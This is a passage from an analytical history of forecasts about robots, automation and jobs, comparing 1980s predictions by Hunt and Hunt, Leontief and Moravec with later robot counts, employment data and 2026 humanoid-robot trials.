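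Hunt and Hunt forecast that robots would take 27 to 37 per cent of painting jobs in the car industry and 15 to 20 per cent of welding jobs, but thought that enough workers would leave voluntarily to make layoffs unnecessary. They expected the harm to fall on young people who could not get factory jobs. They also forecast that robots would create 32,000 to 64,000 jobs, more than half of them for technicians and engineers, while the jobs that disappeared would be ones that needed little training.

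### Claims of millions of jobs

Other forecasts from the same years were far larger. The economist Pat Choate expected 10 to 15 million manufacturing workers, and a similar number in services, to lose their existing jobs as American factories adopted robots and production moved abroad. He expected much of this to happen by the late 1980s. Marvin Cetron and Thomas O'Toole predicted up to 1.5 million robot technicians by 1990. Newsweek published an estimate that another 800,000 people would be making robots.

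Hunt and Hunt challenged these claims by comparing them with the number of robots expected. Even the most optimistic industry experts expected no more than 150,000 by 1990. 1.5 million technicians would mean ten for each robot, and more robot technicians than the country then had engineering and science technicians of every kind. Robot makers would employ more people than the car industry. At two jobs per robot, 150,000 robots would displace 300,000 workers, and displacing ten million would take five million robots. Choate had also blamed foreign competition, so this does not refute the whole forecast, but it shows that robots could have caused only a small part of such a loss.

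Two earlier machines gave a rough idea of how fast robots might spread. The number of computers in the United States grew by about 26 per cent a year from 1961 to 1979. Numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal by following coded instructions, were more like robots. In the early 1960s people thought these tools threatened machine operators' jobs, but the number of tools grew by only about 15 per cent a year from 1965 to 1981. After 25 years on the market, they made up 3 or 4 per cent of metal-cutting tools.

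Ordinary productivity growth could eliminate far more jobs than robots. Hunt and Hunt calculated that 4.6 million manufacturing jobs would disappear by 1990 if output per factory worker rose by 2.1 per cent a year, as it had in the late 1970s, and total output stayed the same. Their forecast of jobs lost to robots was between 2 and 4 per cent of that number. Output usually grew too, which is why earlier productivity gains had not left millions of people out of work.

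### The robot count in 1990

The United States had 37,000 industrial robots in September 1991, according to a Los Angeles Times story, *U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race* (1991). That was nine months after the date the forecasts were for, so the count makes them look slightly more accurate than they were. The table compares this count with the main forecasts that Hunt and Hunt collected. They came from the trade association, the investment analysts Paul Aron and Laura Conigliaro, a University of Michigan survey of experts, and Joseph Engelberger, the head of the largest American robot maker.

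| Forecaster | Robots expected in 1990 | Multiple of the actual number |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt and Hunt | 50,000–100,000 | 1.4–2.7 |
| Trade association | 75,000–100,000 | 2.0–2.7 |
| Aron | 94,000–95,000 | 2.6 |
| Conigliaro | 122,000 | 3.3 |
| University of Michigan survey | 150,000 | 4.1 |
| Engelberger | 150,000 | 4.1 |

Every forecast was too high, including the most cautious. WardsAuto's *Record robot sales* (1995) gives a trade association estimate of 53,000 robots in January 1995, so the country passed 50,000 about four years late. At two jobs per robot, the 37,000 robots of 1991 had displaced about 74,000 jobs, also below the forecast range. But Hunt and Hunt overestimated the loss by tens of thousands of jobs, while Choate had predicted the loss of millions. American factories employed slightly more people in 1990 than in 1983, so they could have lost ten million jobs only if they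 had also created more than ten million new ones.

Hunt and Hunt cited the spread of computers and numerically controlled tools to argue against more extreme forecasts for robots. They then forecast faster growth than either precedent, at 30 to 40 per cent a year, partly because the car makers' plans implied it. If robots had spread from 1982 at the 25 per cent a year they took as typical of computers, there would have been about 42,000 in 1990. At the rate of numerically controlled tools, there would have been about 21,000. The actual growth rate was about 21 per cent, closer to both precedents than to their forecast.

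The car makers did not carry out those plans on schedule. The Los Angeles Times reports that GMFanuc, a joint venture of General Motors and a Japanese firm, lost $90 million in orders when car companies cited slow sales and a shortage of cash, and that its sales fell to a low of $103 million in 1987. Conigliaro and Aron had both expected American robot sales of about $2 billion in 1990, but orders that year were $517 million, a record. Craig Jennings of the robot maker Motoman, interviewed for the Association for Advancing Automation's *Automation Advances Expand Robot Applications* (2001), recalled hearing in the early 1980s that the industry would reach $1 billion by 1990, but it did not reach that figure until 1999.

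Earlier forecasts may have contributed to the boom that forecasters projected forward. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, manufacturers bought robots in the late 1970s and early 1980s partly because analysts predicted large productivity gains and partly because they feared foreign competitors. Purchases based on a forecast are a poor guide to later growth, because firms will stop buying if the gains do not appear.

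### Factory jobs up to 2025

Nobody can strictly score the statement that it was "conceivable" for robots to replace almost all operatives by 2025, but in American factories they had not done so. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2025 show roughly nine million production workers in manufacturing, a wider group than operatives that includes skilled trades and labourers. Nearly two million Americans still worked as assemblers and fabricators. The number of production workers had fallen by about a third from the 13.7 million that Hunt and Hunt give for 1977. Much of the fall came between 2000 and 2010, a decade of two recessions and rapidly growing imports from China.

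There were also far too few robots to replace eight million operatives, which would have taken four million robots at two jobs each. Control Design (2020) reports an International Federation of Robotics count of about 293,000 in American factories, after sales of 33,300 in 2019. To reach four million by 2025, the 5,500 robots of 1981 would have had to double every 4.6 years, or grow by 16 per cent a year. That would have seemed modest at the time, because the number had been growing by about a third each year, but the growth rate kept falling.

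| Date | Robots in the United States | Average yearly growth since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| April 1970 | 200 | |
| End of 1982 | about 7,000 | 32% |
| September 1991 | 37,000 | 21% |
| January 1995 | 53,000 | 11% |
| About 2005 | 158,000 | 10% |
| End of 2019 | 293,000 | 5% |

The figure for 2005 comes from the trade association, as reported in Assembly's *Robotics Industry Had a Record 2005*. The associations may have counted differently, so the last growth rate is less certain than the others, but the slowdown is too large to be a counting error. The slowdown also explains why forecasters were only moderately wrong about 1990 but very wrong about later dates. If the growth rate of the 1970s had continued, American factories would have had four million robots by about 2006.

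The assumption of two jobs per robot may have been too low. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo studied the effect of robots on American employment from 1990 to 2007. According to the Chicago Booth Review, they found that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of the population in work by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points. If about 60 per cent of adults have jobs, a thousand workers correspond to nearly 1,700 adults, so each robot eliminated between three and six jobs. This estimate includes jobs lost at local shops and suppliers, which lose business when a factory cuts staff.

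American factories added roughly 121,000 robots between 1991 and 2005. If each robot eliminated three to six jobs, the total was about 360,000 to 730,000. American manufacturing lost nearly four million jobs from 1990 to 2007, so robots can account for only a modest part of the decline, even on the higher estimate. They had still not displaced the one million operatives whom Ayres and Miller thought the robots of 1981 could replace.

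### An input-output projection to 2000

Robots take jobs in one industry while creating work in others, such as the firms that make them. Wassily Leontief had won the Nobel prize in economics for a method that keeps track of both effects. Input-output analysis uses a table that lists, for each industry, what it must buy from every other industry to produce one unit of output. A second list gives the number of workers that each unit requires. With *x* as the output of every industry, *A* as the table of purchases and *d* as what final customers buy, the calculation is:

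x = A·x + d, which gives x = (I − A)⁻¹·d

*I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The first equation requires industries to produce enough for each other as well as for final customers. Multiplying each industry's output by its workers per unit and adding the results then gives total employment.

Suppose customers buy 1,000 units of office services, such as processed insurance claims, and offices buy computers from a second industry. Making one computer takes eight workers and a tenth of a unit of office services. The table uses invented figures to show what happens when offices replace some of their staff with computers.

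| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Office staff per unit of office services | 10 | 8 |
| Computers per unit of office services | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Office staff needed | 10,020 | 8,081 |
| Computer makers needed | 160 | 808 |
| All workers needed | 10,180 | 8,889 |

Offices need 20 per cent fewer people for each unit of work, but the economy as a whole saves only 13 per cent of its labour, because five times as many people are making computers.

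In *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers* (1986), Leontief and Duchin forecast how automation would affect employment across the American economy, with particular attention to manufacturing, offices, schools and health care. They compared a scenario for 2000 in which industries still used the technology of 1980 with others in which computers, robots and automatic machine tools spread at slower or faster rates. They based the future entries in their input-output tables on judgements about particular machines. This was more detailed than extending a single trend, but the dates depended just as heavily on guesses about the speed of adoption.

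With fast automation, the economy could produce the same goods and services in 2000 with over 20 million fewer workers than in the reference scenario, a reduction of about 12 per cent. The reference scenario was an imaginary economy that had stopped adopting new machines twenty years earlier, so the 20 million figure was not a forecast of unemployment. Leontief and Duchin concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the economy moved smoothly to the new technology.

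That conclusion was correct. American unemployment averaged 4.0 per cent in 2000, and about 137 million people had jobs, compared with 99 million in 1980. The labour estimates were less accurate. If 20 million workers were 12 per cent of the reference total, that total was about 170 million, and even the scenario with the fastest automation required around 150 million. The actual economy employed fewer people than that and still had low unemployment. The size of a labour saving is therefore a poor guide to unemployment, because wages, hours and the amount people buy also change.

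The projection was more accurate about which jobs would decline as a share of employment. Leontief and Duchin expected clerical workers to fall from nearly 18 per cent of the workforce in 1978 to about 11 per cent in 2000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 16 per cent of workers in administrative support in 1983, the first year of a new classification, and about 14 per cent in 2000. The share fell much more slowly than forecast, even though offices bought huge numbers of computers roughly when expected. The number of these workers rose by more than two million because total employment grew.

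### Horses, hours and income

Leontief's own essays were gloomier than the projection. In Scientific American in September 1982, he argued that earlier machines had replaced human muscle, whereas computers were taking over the functions of the nervous system, in services as well as factories. He saw no reason to think that labour would remain the most important factor of production. In a short article of 1983, he compared workers with horses. When tractors arrived, a farmer could not save the horses' jobs by feeding them less oats, so he got rid of them, which caused no political trouble because "horses don't vote". Conversable Economist reprints long passages from both pieces.

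Simon had used horses to argue nearly the opposite, that the supply of people does not shrink when demand for them falls, so wages would adjust instead. Leontief's remark about oats is a reply to that argument. A wage cut saves a job only if the worker can live on the lower wage and still costs less than the machine. But the comparison with horses assumes that people also have only one kind of work to offer. A displaced typist can learn other work, as long as there is some that machines do not do more cheaply.

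As evidence for his view, Leontief noted that unemployment had been higher after each recent recession than after the one before. Conversable Economist points out that the trend did not continue, with unemployment at or below 5.5 per cent for long periods in the following decades. But inequality increased, and workers with few skills did badly. Leontief was wrong about the number of jobs but had reason to worry about how the gains would be divided.

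He wanted to divide both work and income more evenly, without obstructing new technology. He based his case for shorter hours on the average working week in American manufacturing, which had fallen from 67 hours in 1870 to a little under 42 by the mid-1940s and then stopped falling. At the earlier rate it would have reached about 33 hours by 1982, instead of about 39. Conversable Economist objects that people chose to take later gains as better goods, such as modern medicine and housing, and would not accept the living standards of the 1940s in return for more free time. Some unions bargained for shorter hours as a defence against machines. Ayres and Miller found that the car workers' union had won 26 extra paid days off per member over three years, to spread the remaining work among more people.

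Leontief illustrated the problem of income with Adam and Eve, who lived well in Paradise without working. If machines recreated those conditions and wages remained the only source of income, "everyone would starve in Paradise". He therefore wanted government to supplement wages with money from other kinds of income. His model was a prosperous Iowa farm, where fifty years earlier the family had worked 75 or 80 hours a week for what was essentially a wage. Now they worked much less and earned most of their income from their machinery. The change was painless because the same family received both the wages and the return on capital.

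Most of the farm population had a different experience. Agriculture employed between a quarter and 30 per cent of American workers fifty years before Leontief wrote, and 2 or 3 per cent by 1982, according to Conversable Economist. For each family that came to own a mechanised farm, many neighbours had to leave farming. The example is good evidence that people can prosper when they own the machines that do the work, but it doesn't show how everyone else could become an owner.

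The AI researcher Nils Nilsson was more optimistic in *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (1984). He expected AI to drastically reduce the need for human toil, and thought people should welcome this because most would rather spend their time on something other than their jobs. He believed they feared it because they depended on jobs for income and had learned to depend on them for self-respect. Nilsson and Leontief agreed that the income problem needed a political solution, but neither had shown that the problem was close. In the 1980s the great majority of adults who lost a job could still find another, though often at lower pay.

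### How governments used the forecasts

Some officials repeated the largest numbers. Raymond Donovan, the US Secretary of Labor, said in a speech that by 1990 half the workers in any factory might be engineers, technicians and other white-collar specialists. Hunt and Hunt gave this as an example of a policymaker misled by poor information. Congress's Joint Economic Committee took evidence on robots and jobs in 1982 and 1983 but had little solid research to draw on. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, warned in its own 1982 study of automation and employment that it had not verified most of the material, much of which was the opinion of people involved in the subject.

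Ayres and Miller wanted industry and government to identify vulnerable workers well before their jobs disappeared, forecast the skills employers would need, and help people retrain and move. In related papers they accused public training programmes of teaching obsolete skills. Hunt and Hunt replied that a theoretical estimate for an indefinite future could not prove that accusation, and that the Carnegie-Mellon study had not examined which occupations were growing. They thought community colleges might already be training too many robot technicians. They were right to urge caution, since robots arrived more slowly than even they expected. The 1.5 million technicians forecast by Cetron and O'Toole would have amounted to about 40 for every robot in the country.

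Michigan treated robots as an opportunity as well as a threat. In 1981 its governor, William Milliken, made robotics the first priority in a plan to rebuild the state's economy, and the state set up an Industrial Technology Institute to help local manufacturers make and use the new machines. A state committee on occupational information also asked the Upjohn Institute for the study that became Hunt and Hunt's book. The plan succeeded in part. By 1986 Michigan had 31 robot manufacturers, more than any other state, according to the Chicago Fed, although the national industry was already in trouble.

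By the end of the decade officials in Washington were worried that American factories had too few robots. The Commerce Department's *National Security Assessment of the U.S. Robotics Industry* records that shipments of American-made robots fell by a third between 1984 and 1989, from $225.5 million to $150.6 million, while imports doubled. Japan had 176,000 robots in 1991, nearly five times as many as the United States, and the industry's trade association told the Los Angeles Times that this was a bad sign for American competitiveness. Hunt and Hunt had suggested in 1983 that some American industries were suffering more from too little automation than from too much.

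## Hans Moravec's estimates of when computers would match the brain

From the 1970s onwards, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Stanford and later at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated how much computing the human brain does. He projected the fall in computer prices forward to find when a machine could do as much, and predicted when the robots he expected to follow would arrive. Factory robots of the early 1980s could weld a car body but had great trouble picking a loose part out of a bin, and Moravec blamed their computers, which he thought were about a million times too slow. Journalists later used his argument in articles about jobs, and William Nordhaus and other economists compared computers with brains in their models.

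### From the retina to the brain

Roboticists had already written programs that do roughly the same job as the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec used these programs to estimate how much computing power would match a given amount of nerve tissue. He explained the calculation for general readers in *Rise of the Robots*, a 1999 Scientific American article.

The retina's circuitry checks each of about a million small patches of the image for an edge or a movement ten times a second, making 10 million detections a second. An efficient vision program needs at least 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer doing the retina's job must execute a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The circuitry weighs 0.02 grams and the brain 1,500 grams, or 75,000 times as much.

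10 million detections a second × 100 instructions = 1,000 MIPS

1,000 MIPS × 75,000 = 75 million MIPS

Moravec rounded this up to 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second.

Moravec started from what the retina achieves, so he did not need to know how much each neuron computes. The step from the retina to the whole brain is much less secure, because it assumes that a gram of brain does as much computing as a gram of retina. He had made the same assumption, using volume instead of weight, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), and several readers challenged that paper in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998).

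One of them, Anders Sandberg, who worked on computer models of the brain, pointed out that the retina is an unusually regular and highly optimised structure. He preferred to count neurons. He estimated that the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, which implies 1 million to 10 million MIPS. This would make Moravec's estimate 10 to 100 times too large, though Sandberg thought it made the estimate too small. His second method counted signals between groups of cells in the cortex and gave 10 billion MIPS. Moravec replied that evolution can build one large neuron as easily as two small ones, so volume is the better guide. He conceded that the retina might do more or less computing than other tissue of the same size. Sandberg's lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of 10,000, or just over 13 doublings, which would take about 13 years if computing power doubles every year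 and 27 if it doubles every two.

Moravec also used chess to check his estimate. IBM's Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine each one. At chess, the machine was therefore equivalent to a computer of about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took their close match as support. But nobody had measured that fraction. If his estimate for the brain had been ten times higher, one three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, so the chess result is a weak test of his estimate.

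### Twenty years or forty

In the 1999 article, Moravec reported that computing power for a given price had doubled every two years before the 1980s, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the 1990s. He said that a typical personal computer would have to become at least a million times more powerful to match a brain, and that this would take 30 or 40 years "at the present pace". A millionfold increase requires about 20 doublings, which would take 20 years at the 1990s rate. Thirty years implies a doubling time of 18 months, and 40 years implies two years, so he was using the rates of earlier decades.

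The computers he mentioned were also less than a million times slower than the brain. A $1,600 Apple laptop ran at 500 MIPS and high-end desktop machines at about 1,000, making them 200,000 and 100,000 times slower. If speeds doubled every year, both would have caught up with the brain by about 2017. Moravec had assumed this faster rate the year before. In a small model he wrote during the peer commentary, a millionfold gap closes in year 20, and he told another reader that he was working towards "AI around 2020".

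He did not explain the longer estimate, but it was the better one. The version of Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* that Moravec updated in 2008 cites a $1,099 Apple laptop that runs at about 10,000 MIPS. Computing power per dollar had therefore risen 29-fold in about nine years, doubling every 22 months. In 1998 he had seen hints in his graph of even shorter doubling times to come.

### Four dates in twenty-five years

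Between the 1970s and the 1990s, Moravec postponed his estimated date by more than forty years. He gave his reasons in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), and the table draws on that account and his earlier papers.

| When he made the estimate | Brain's operations per second | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | about 1 trillion | Linked processors costing $1 million | about 1986 |
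| End of the 1970s | about 1 trillion | Supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | about 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | $1,000 personal computer | about 2030 |

Moravec made his first estimate in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976). He compared the brain's 40 billion neurons, each able to switch a thousand times a second, with the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, and found the brain about a million times more powerful. A thousand dollars would buy a processor and memory somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10, so a million dollars would buy a thousand of them. He expected the price to fall a thousandfold in ten years, so that a million dollars would buy a million. His own price chart showed only a tenfold fall every five years, which would have delayed this until 1991. In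 *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, which he revised in 1978, he still hoped for human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade".

In 2004 Moravec recalled a plan from 1974 for a project on the scale of the Apollo moon programme, which would cost a few billion dollars. Nobody funded such a project. By the mid-1980s he doubted that AI researchers would even get a supercomputer, so he asked instead when an ordinary computer would be powerful enough. He also twice raised his estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain, first to 10 trillion operations a second, by scaling up his retina calculation by the number of neurons, and then to 100 trillion, by scaling it up by volume.

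Between the first and last rows of the table, the threshold rose a hundredfold and the budget fell a thousandfold. Together these changes add nearly 17 doublings, or 25 to 33 years at the rates of the 1970s and 1980s, which explains most of the delay. The price trend held, but it supported dates from 1986 to 2030, depending on how big a machine Moravec thought somebody would buy.

Moravec's final budget was based on his 1998 argument that humanlike machines would make sense only when they cost less than people, "say when their 'brains' cost about $1,000". His last date was therefore an estimate of when the computer would be cheap enough, but it excluded the cost of the robot's body and programming.

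### Computer prices in the 2020s

Supercomputers reached Moravec's thresholds early. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he expected a $10 million machine to perform 10 trillion operations a second before 2010. Virginia Tech passed that level in 2004 by linking 1,100 Apple computers for about $6 million, as Moravec noted. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 100 trillion the following year.

Whether cheap machines have met the forecast depends on what counts as an operation. In January 2025 Nvidia launched two graphics cards, the RTX 5080 at $999 and the RTX 5090 at $1,999. At their peak they perform about 56 trillion and 105 trillion calculations a second, respectively, on ordinary decimal numbers, and more on less precise ones. Prices had roughly doubled since 1998, so the more expensive card cost about $1,000 in 1998 dollars. If each of these calculations counts as an operation, the hardware forecast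 came true about five years early, ignoring the cost of the rest of the computer.

Moravec took his MIPS figures from tests of general-purpose programs, whereas a graphics card reaches its peak speed only when it does the same calculation on thousands of numbers at once. A desktop processor with 16 cores, running at 5 billion cycles a second and completing four instructions per cycle, manages about 320,000 MIPS, or a three-hundredth of what he thought was needed to match a brain. The graphics card is probably the fairer comparison, because detecting edges in a million patches of an image is the kind of repetitive work it does well.

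Moravec also estimated that a brain holds 100 million megabytes, at one byte for each of its 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. The RTX 5090 graphics card has 32,000 megabytes of fast memory, about 3,000 times too little. His forecast for speed was close, but memory has not grown in step with speed as he expected.

### Lizard, mouse, monkey, human

Moravec expected robots to retrace the evolution of animal intelligence. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he assigned each generation of robots to a decade, and in 1999 he added an estimate of each generation's computing power.

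| Generation | Decade | MIPS | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 2000–2010 | 5,000 | Carries out programmed chores |
| Mouse | 2010–2020 | 100,000 | Learns from success and failure |
| Monkey | 2020–2030 | 5 million | Rehearses tasks in simulation and learns by imitation |
| Human | 2030–2040 | 100 million | Reasons in general terms |

Moravec predicted that by 2010 the first generation of robots would be as big as people and able to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. Nobody sold such a machine in 2010. Millions of homes had a small robot vacuum cleaner, but Moravec wrote in 2008 that the best-known model, the Roomba, moved at random and could get trapped in clutter. Seegrid, the company he helped to found, had sold its first dozen self-driving warehouse tugs by late 2007.

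In 2008 a few desktop machines already reached 50,000 MIPS, ten times what Moravec had estimated in 1999 that a lizard-like robot needed, so slow computers do not explain the failure. His estimate of the required speed rose from 1,000 MIPS in 1991 to 5,000 in 1999 and 20,000 in the 2008 revision, when he still suggested that the robots might arrive by 2010. Because he raised the requirement as computers got faster, his forecast is hard to prove wrong.

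The later generations are harder to score because robots now use their methods but lack their abilities. Researchers train robots by reward, in simulation and from recordings of people, the methods Moravec assigned to his mouse and monkey generations. Yet robots trained in these ways still can't reliably do the chores he expected of the lizard generation. He did not expect the human generation until 2040.

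Moravec wrote in 1999 that customers wanted a robot to run for six months without a serious problem, and sent back machines that got stuck in a corner after a flawless month. The last few per cent of reliability can take decades to achieve, as in driving. In 1995 Navlab V, an experimental vehicle from Carnegie Mellon, steered itself for more than 95 per cent of a journey across the United States using a 25-MIPS laptop. Thirty years later Waymo, the leading American driverless taxi company, served five major cities and still used remote staff to help its cars in ambiguous situations.

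### General-purpose robots in 2026

Factories now use a few humanoid robots, mostly in tests, according to Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026). In the best-documented trial, at BMW's plant in South Carolina, a robot called Figure 02 placed more than 90,000 metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. In June 2026 BMW brought in the robot's successor, Figure 03, to sort mixed parts from large containers, which is close to the bin-picking task that robots could not do in 1981.

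Speed is still a problem for humanoid robots. The Chinese bearing maker ZhaoFeng Mechanical has 15 of them loading parts, with a success rate above 98 per cent, but they take 35 to 40 seconds per cycle, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. A robot is therefore cheaper per part only if an hour of its time costs less than about 40 per cent of an hour of the worker's. At a 98 per cent success rate, a robot working without a break would also fail about twice an hour, though a dropped part might not stop the line. The same report forecasts that humanoids will need at least another eight years before they can do highly technical work in car production, such as wiring and painting.

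In November 2026 Xiaomi showed humanoid robots sorting car parts over an eight-hour shift, but it did not publish the success rate or how often people had to step in (Playtech, *Roboții umanoizi Xiaomi au muncit opt ore într-o fabrică auto*). The logistics company GXO may put up to 1,000 humanoids into warehouses over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). City News Service gives a forecast of 62,500 humanoids shipped in China in 2026, up from about 18,000 in 2025. For comparison, the world had five million industrial robots of all kinds in 2025.

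Homes are harder for robots than factories because every home is different. In September 2026 the robot maker Figure tested its robots in 30 homes that were not used in their training. The robots completed 56 per cent of trials at tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. 1X sells a home robot called NEO for $20,000, but it can do only basic chores alone, and an employee with a virtual-reality headset guides it through the rest. In an early press test described in SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a person controlled NEO's every movement, and it took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing.

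Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba, has published dated predictions about robots since 2018 and publicly scores them. He predicted that nobody would demonstrate a robot in the laboratory that could get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, before 2026. He expected no expensive product of this kind before 2030 and no affordable one before 2035. In the summer of 2026, Brooks reported in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that nobody had yet given the demonstration. He also predicted that no AI system would have the continuing mental life of a mouse before 2030, and that no robot would seem as intelligent as a dog before 2048. Moravec had forecast mouse-level intelligence by 2020 and human-level intelligence by 2040.

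Brooks has been the more accurate of the two so far, but his predictions were easier to get right. A prediction of "no earlier than 2030" is wrong only if the event happens before then, so it holds even if the event never happens. He also sells warehouse robots of a different design and can be too dismissive of humanoids. Brooks (2026) wrote in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that humanoids had not demonstrated any practical work, although the one at BMW had already been placing parts for months. Figure's home trials came after his summer review and count against his pessimism, though tidying a living room does not test whether a robot can manage stairs.

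His forecast that the dexterity of robots in actual use will remain "pathetic" beyond 2036 is bolder, and some evidence points the other way. The best robot hands match or surpass human ones, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, and the average price of humanoids from the Chinese maker Unitree fell by 72 per cent in two years, to about $23,000. But according to the same article, doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years, and Brooks's forecast is about the harder standard.

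### Whether hardware sets the pace of AI

Moravec's dates for robots rested on the assumption that programs would improve as fast as researchers' computers did. His main evidence was the period from 1960 to 1990, when computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful but AI programs kept running at about 1 MIPS because laboratories kept buying cheaper machines. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he put the cost of a typical AI computer at $10 million in the mid-1960s and $10,000 in the late 1980s. Once the power available to researchers began to rise, programs learned to read print and recognise speech. If he was right, Herbert Simon's forecast for 1980 failed partly because AI researchers never received as much computing power as the price trend suggested they would.

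In March 1998 the economist Robin Hanson questioned Moravec's view that hardware sets the pace of AI progress. If it does, Hanson asked, why not dismiss most AI researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest? Moravec replied that giving one per cent of laboratories everyone's equipment would multiply their computing power by 100, putting them about seven years ahead, but that the political damage would probably cut funding by 90 per cent. Hanson answered that, by Moravec's logic, the plan would speed up progress even with that cut.

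Moravec then wrote down the model with the millionfold gap. In it, a thousand researchers, each with a $100,000 workstation, reach full AI in year 20. If all but ten lose their jobs and those ten get supercomputers, the hardware is ready in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could make enough discoveries by then, because research depends on trial and error and on luck. Hanson pointed out that the model therefore needed to include how the number of trials depends on the number of researchers. Without that, the best plan under the model might be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

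Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of evidence. Moravec's examples, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that many researchers had avoided because they thought those fields needed fast computers. These researchers worked instead on problems they believed were limited by a lack of knowledge, where progress need not follow hardware at all. Moravec agreed that intelligence needs terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as speed. When Hanson pressed him on whether faster computers would supply that knowledge, he said that other bottlenecks might appear in extreme cases but that computing power was the limit for now. Hanson made the stronger case, since Moravec's answer was a statement of belief.

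John McCarthy, who had supervised Moravec at Stanford, proposed a test in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). If a program lacks only speed, it should still work on a slow computer, given enough time. McCarthy calculated from Moravec's figures that a PDP-10 should be able to process one image completely in 160,000 seconds, or under two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. McCarthy doubted that the ideas of 1976 would produce human-level vision even with a billion times the power, and thought that existing computers might be enough with the right program.

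### Deep learning and the missing household robot

Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on examples, has since supported Moravec's view of the value of computing power. Most of its basic parts are old. Brooks traces the artificial neuron to work done by 1960 and a network design for recognising shapes to 1979, but neural networks overtook other computer vision methods only around 2012. By then researchers had fast graphics chips and millions of labelled pictures. McCarthy's test doesn't account for this kind of progress, because a slow computer can run a finished program but can't complete the enormous number of trials needed to find one.

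Most of that computing goes into training, which the retina calculation leaves out. Outsiders estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A machine running at Moravec's 100 trillion operations a second would need more than 6,000 years to do that many. Moravec had already suggested in 1998 that factories would train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones inside them, but even such a computer would have needed six years to train GPT-4.

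Moravec wrongly expected in 1998 that nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of real people were available. He did remark to Hanson that "Microsoft or someone else" might greatly increase its researchers' computing power, and Microsoft later built supercomputers for OpenAI. In the 2020s companies spent billions of dollars on computers for AI, since one trained model can serve millions of customers. They therefore did not have to wait for a $1,000 computer that matched the brain before building language models. The gains in algorithms that Thompson and colleagues estimated also helped.

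Moravec was partly right about the order in which machines would gain human abilities. In 1998 he compared advancing computers to a flood that had covered arithmetic, was reaching chess and theorem proving, and would cover hand-eye coordination and social interaction last. As he predicted, computers learned to prove difficult theorems before they could make a bed. But he expected common sense and intuition to come from robots that first learned to see and move, with reasoning programs added last. Instead, AI systems learned to converse, translate and write programs from text, without a body, and engineers are now using language models to direct robots.

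Data probably explains much of the difference. People had already written down a vast amount of language and mathematics, but they had recorded far less about how they fold towels. In a rare direct comparison from Figure's home trials, reported by Market Business News, a model that had first learned from the company's recordings of human behaviour completed 56 per cent of the tasks, while one trained in the same way without those recordings completed 9 per cent. Figure chose and ran the test itself, but the gap is large, and it is what one would expect if household work is limited by knowledge, as Hanson had suggested some fields were.

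Moravec wrote in 1999 that if he was wrong and computing power was not enough, people would one day find skills that robots could not master even with computers as powerful as a whole brain. Dependable housework fits that description in December 2026, at least if computing power is measured by operations on a graphics card. This does not show that brains have some ability computers lack, because robots are improving quickly and engineers can name more ordinary obstacles, such as scarce data and unreliable machinery. But the lizard-like robot he forecast is already 16 years late, even though the hardware for it was ready on time. For physical work, the year in which computers match the brain is at best the earliest year machines could do the job.

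## Moore's law in the popular debate on jobs, 2003 to 2017

Between 2003 and 2017, two American writers brought the comparison between computers and brains to a wide audience and used it to predict mass unemployment. Marshall Brain, the founder of the website HowStuffWorks, published a series of essays in 2003. Kevin Drum, a journalist at the magazine Mother Jones, wrote long articles in 2013 and 2017. Both projected Moore's law forward to the point where a cheap computer would match a brain, and expected employers to start replacing people in large numbers around then. Economists were also arguing about robots and wages in those years, but most avoided giving dates.

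### Robotic Nation

Brain's *Robotic Nation* starts with a family meal at McDonald's, where his children ordered from a kiosk. He saw kiosks, cash machines and self-service checkouts as the first stage of a change that would end with humanoid robots in most workplaces. He calculated that a processor of 2002 was 10,000 times as fast as one of 1982, but he mostly used a more cautious rate of a thousandfold gain every 20 years. He predicted that in 2020 children would play video games on a $500 machine that performed 10 trillion operations a second. By 2040 a home computer would be a thousand times faster again and could match a human brain, whose speed he estimated at 1 quadrillion operations a second.

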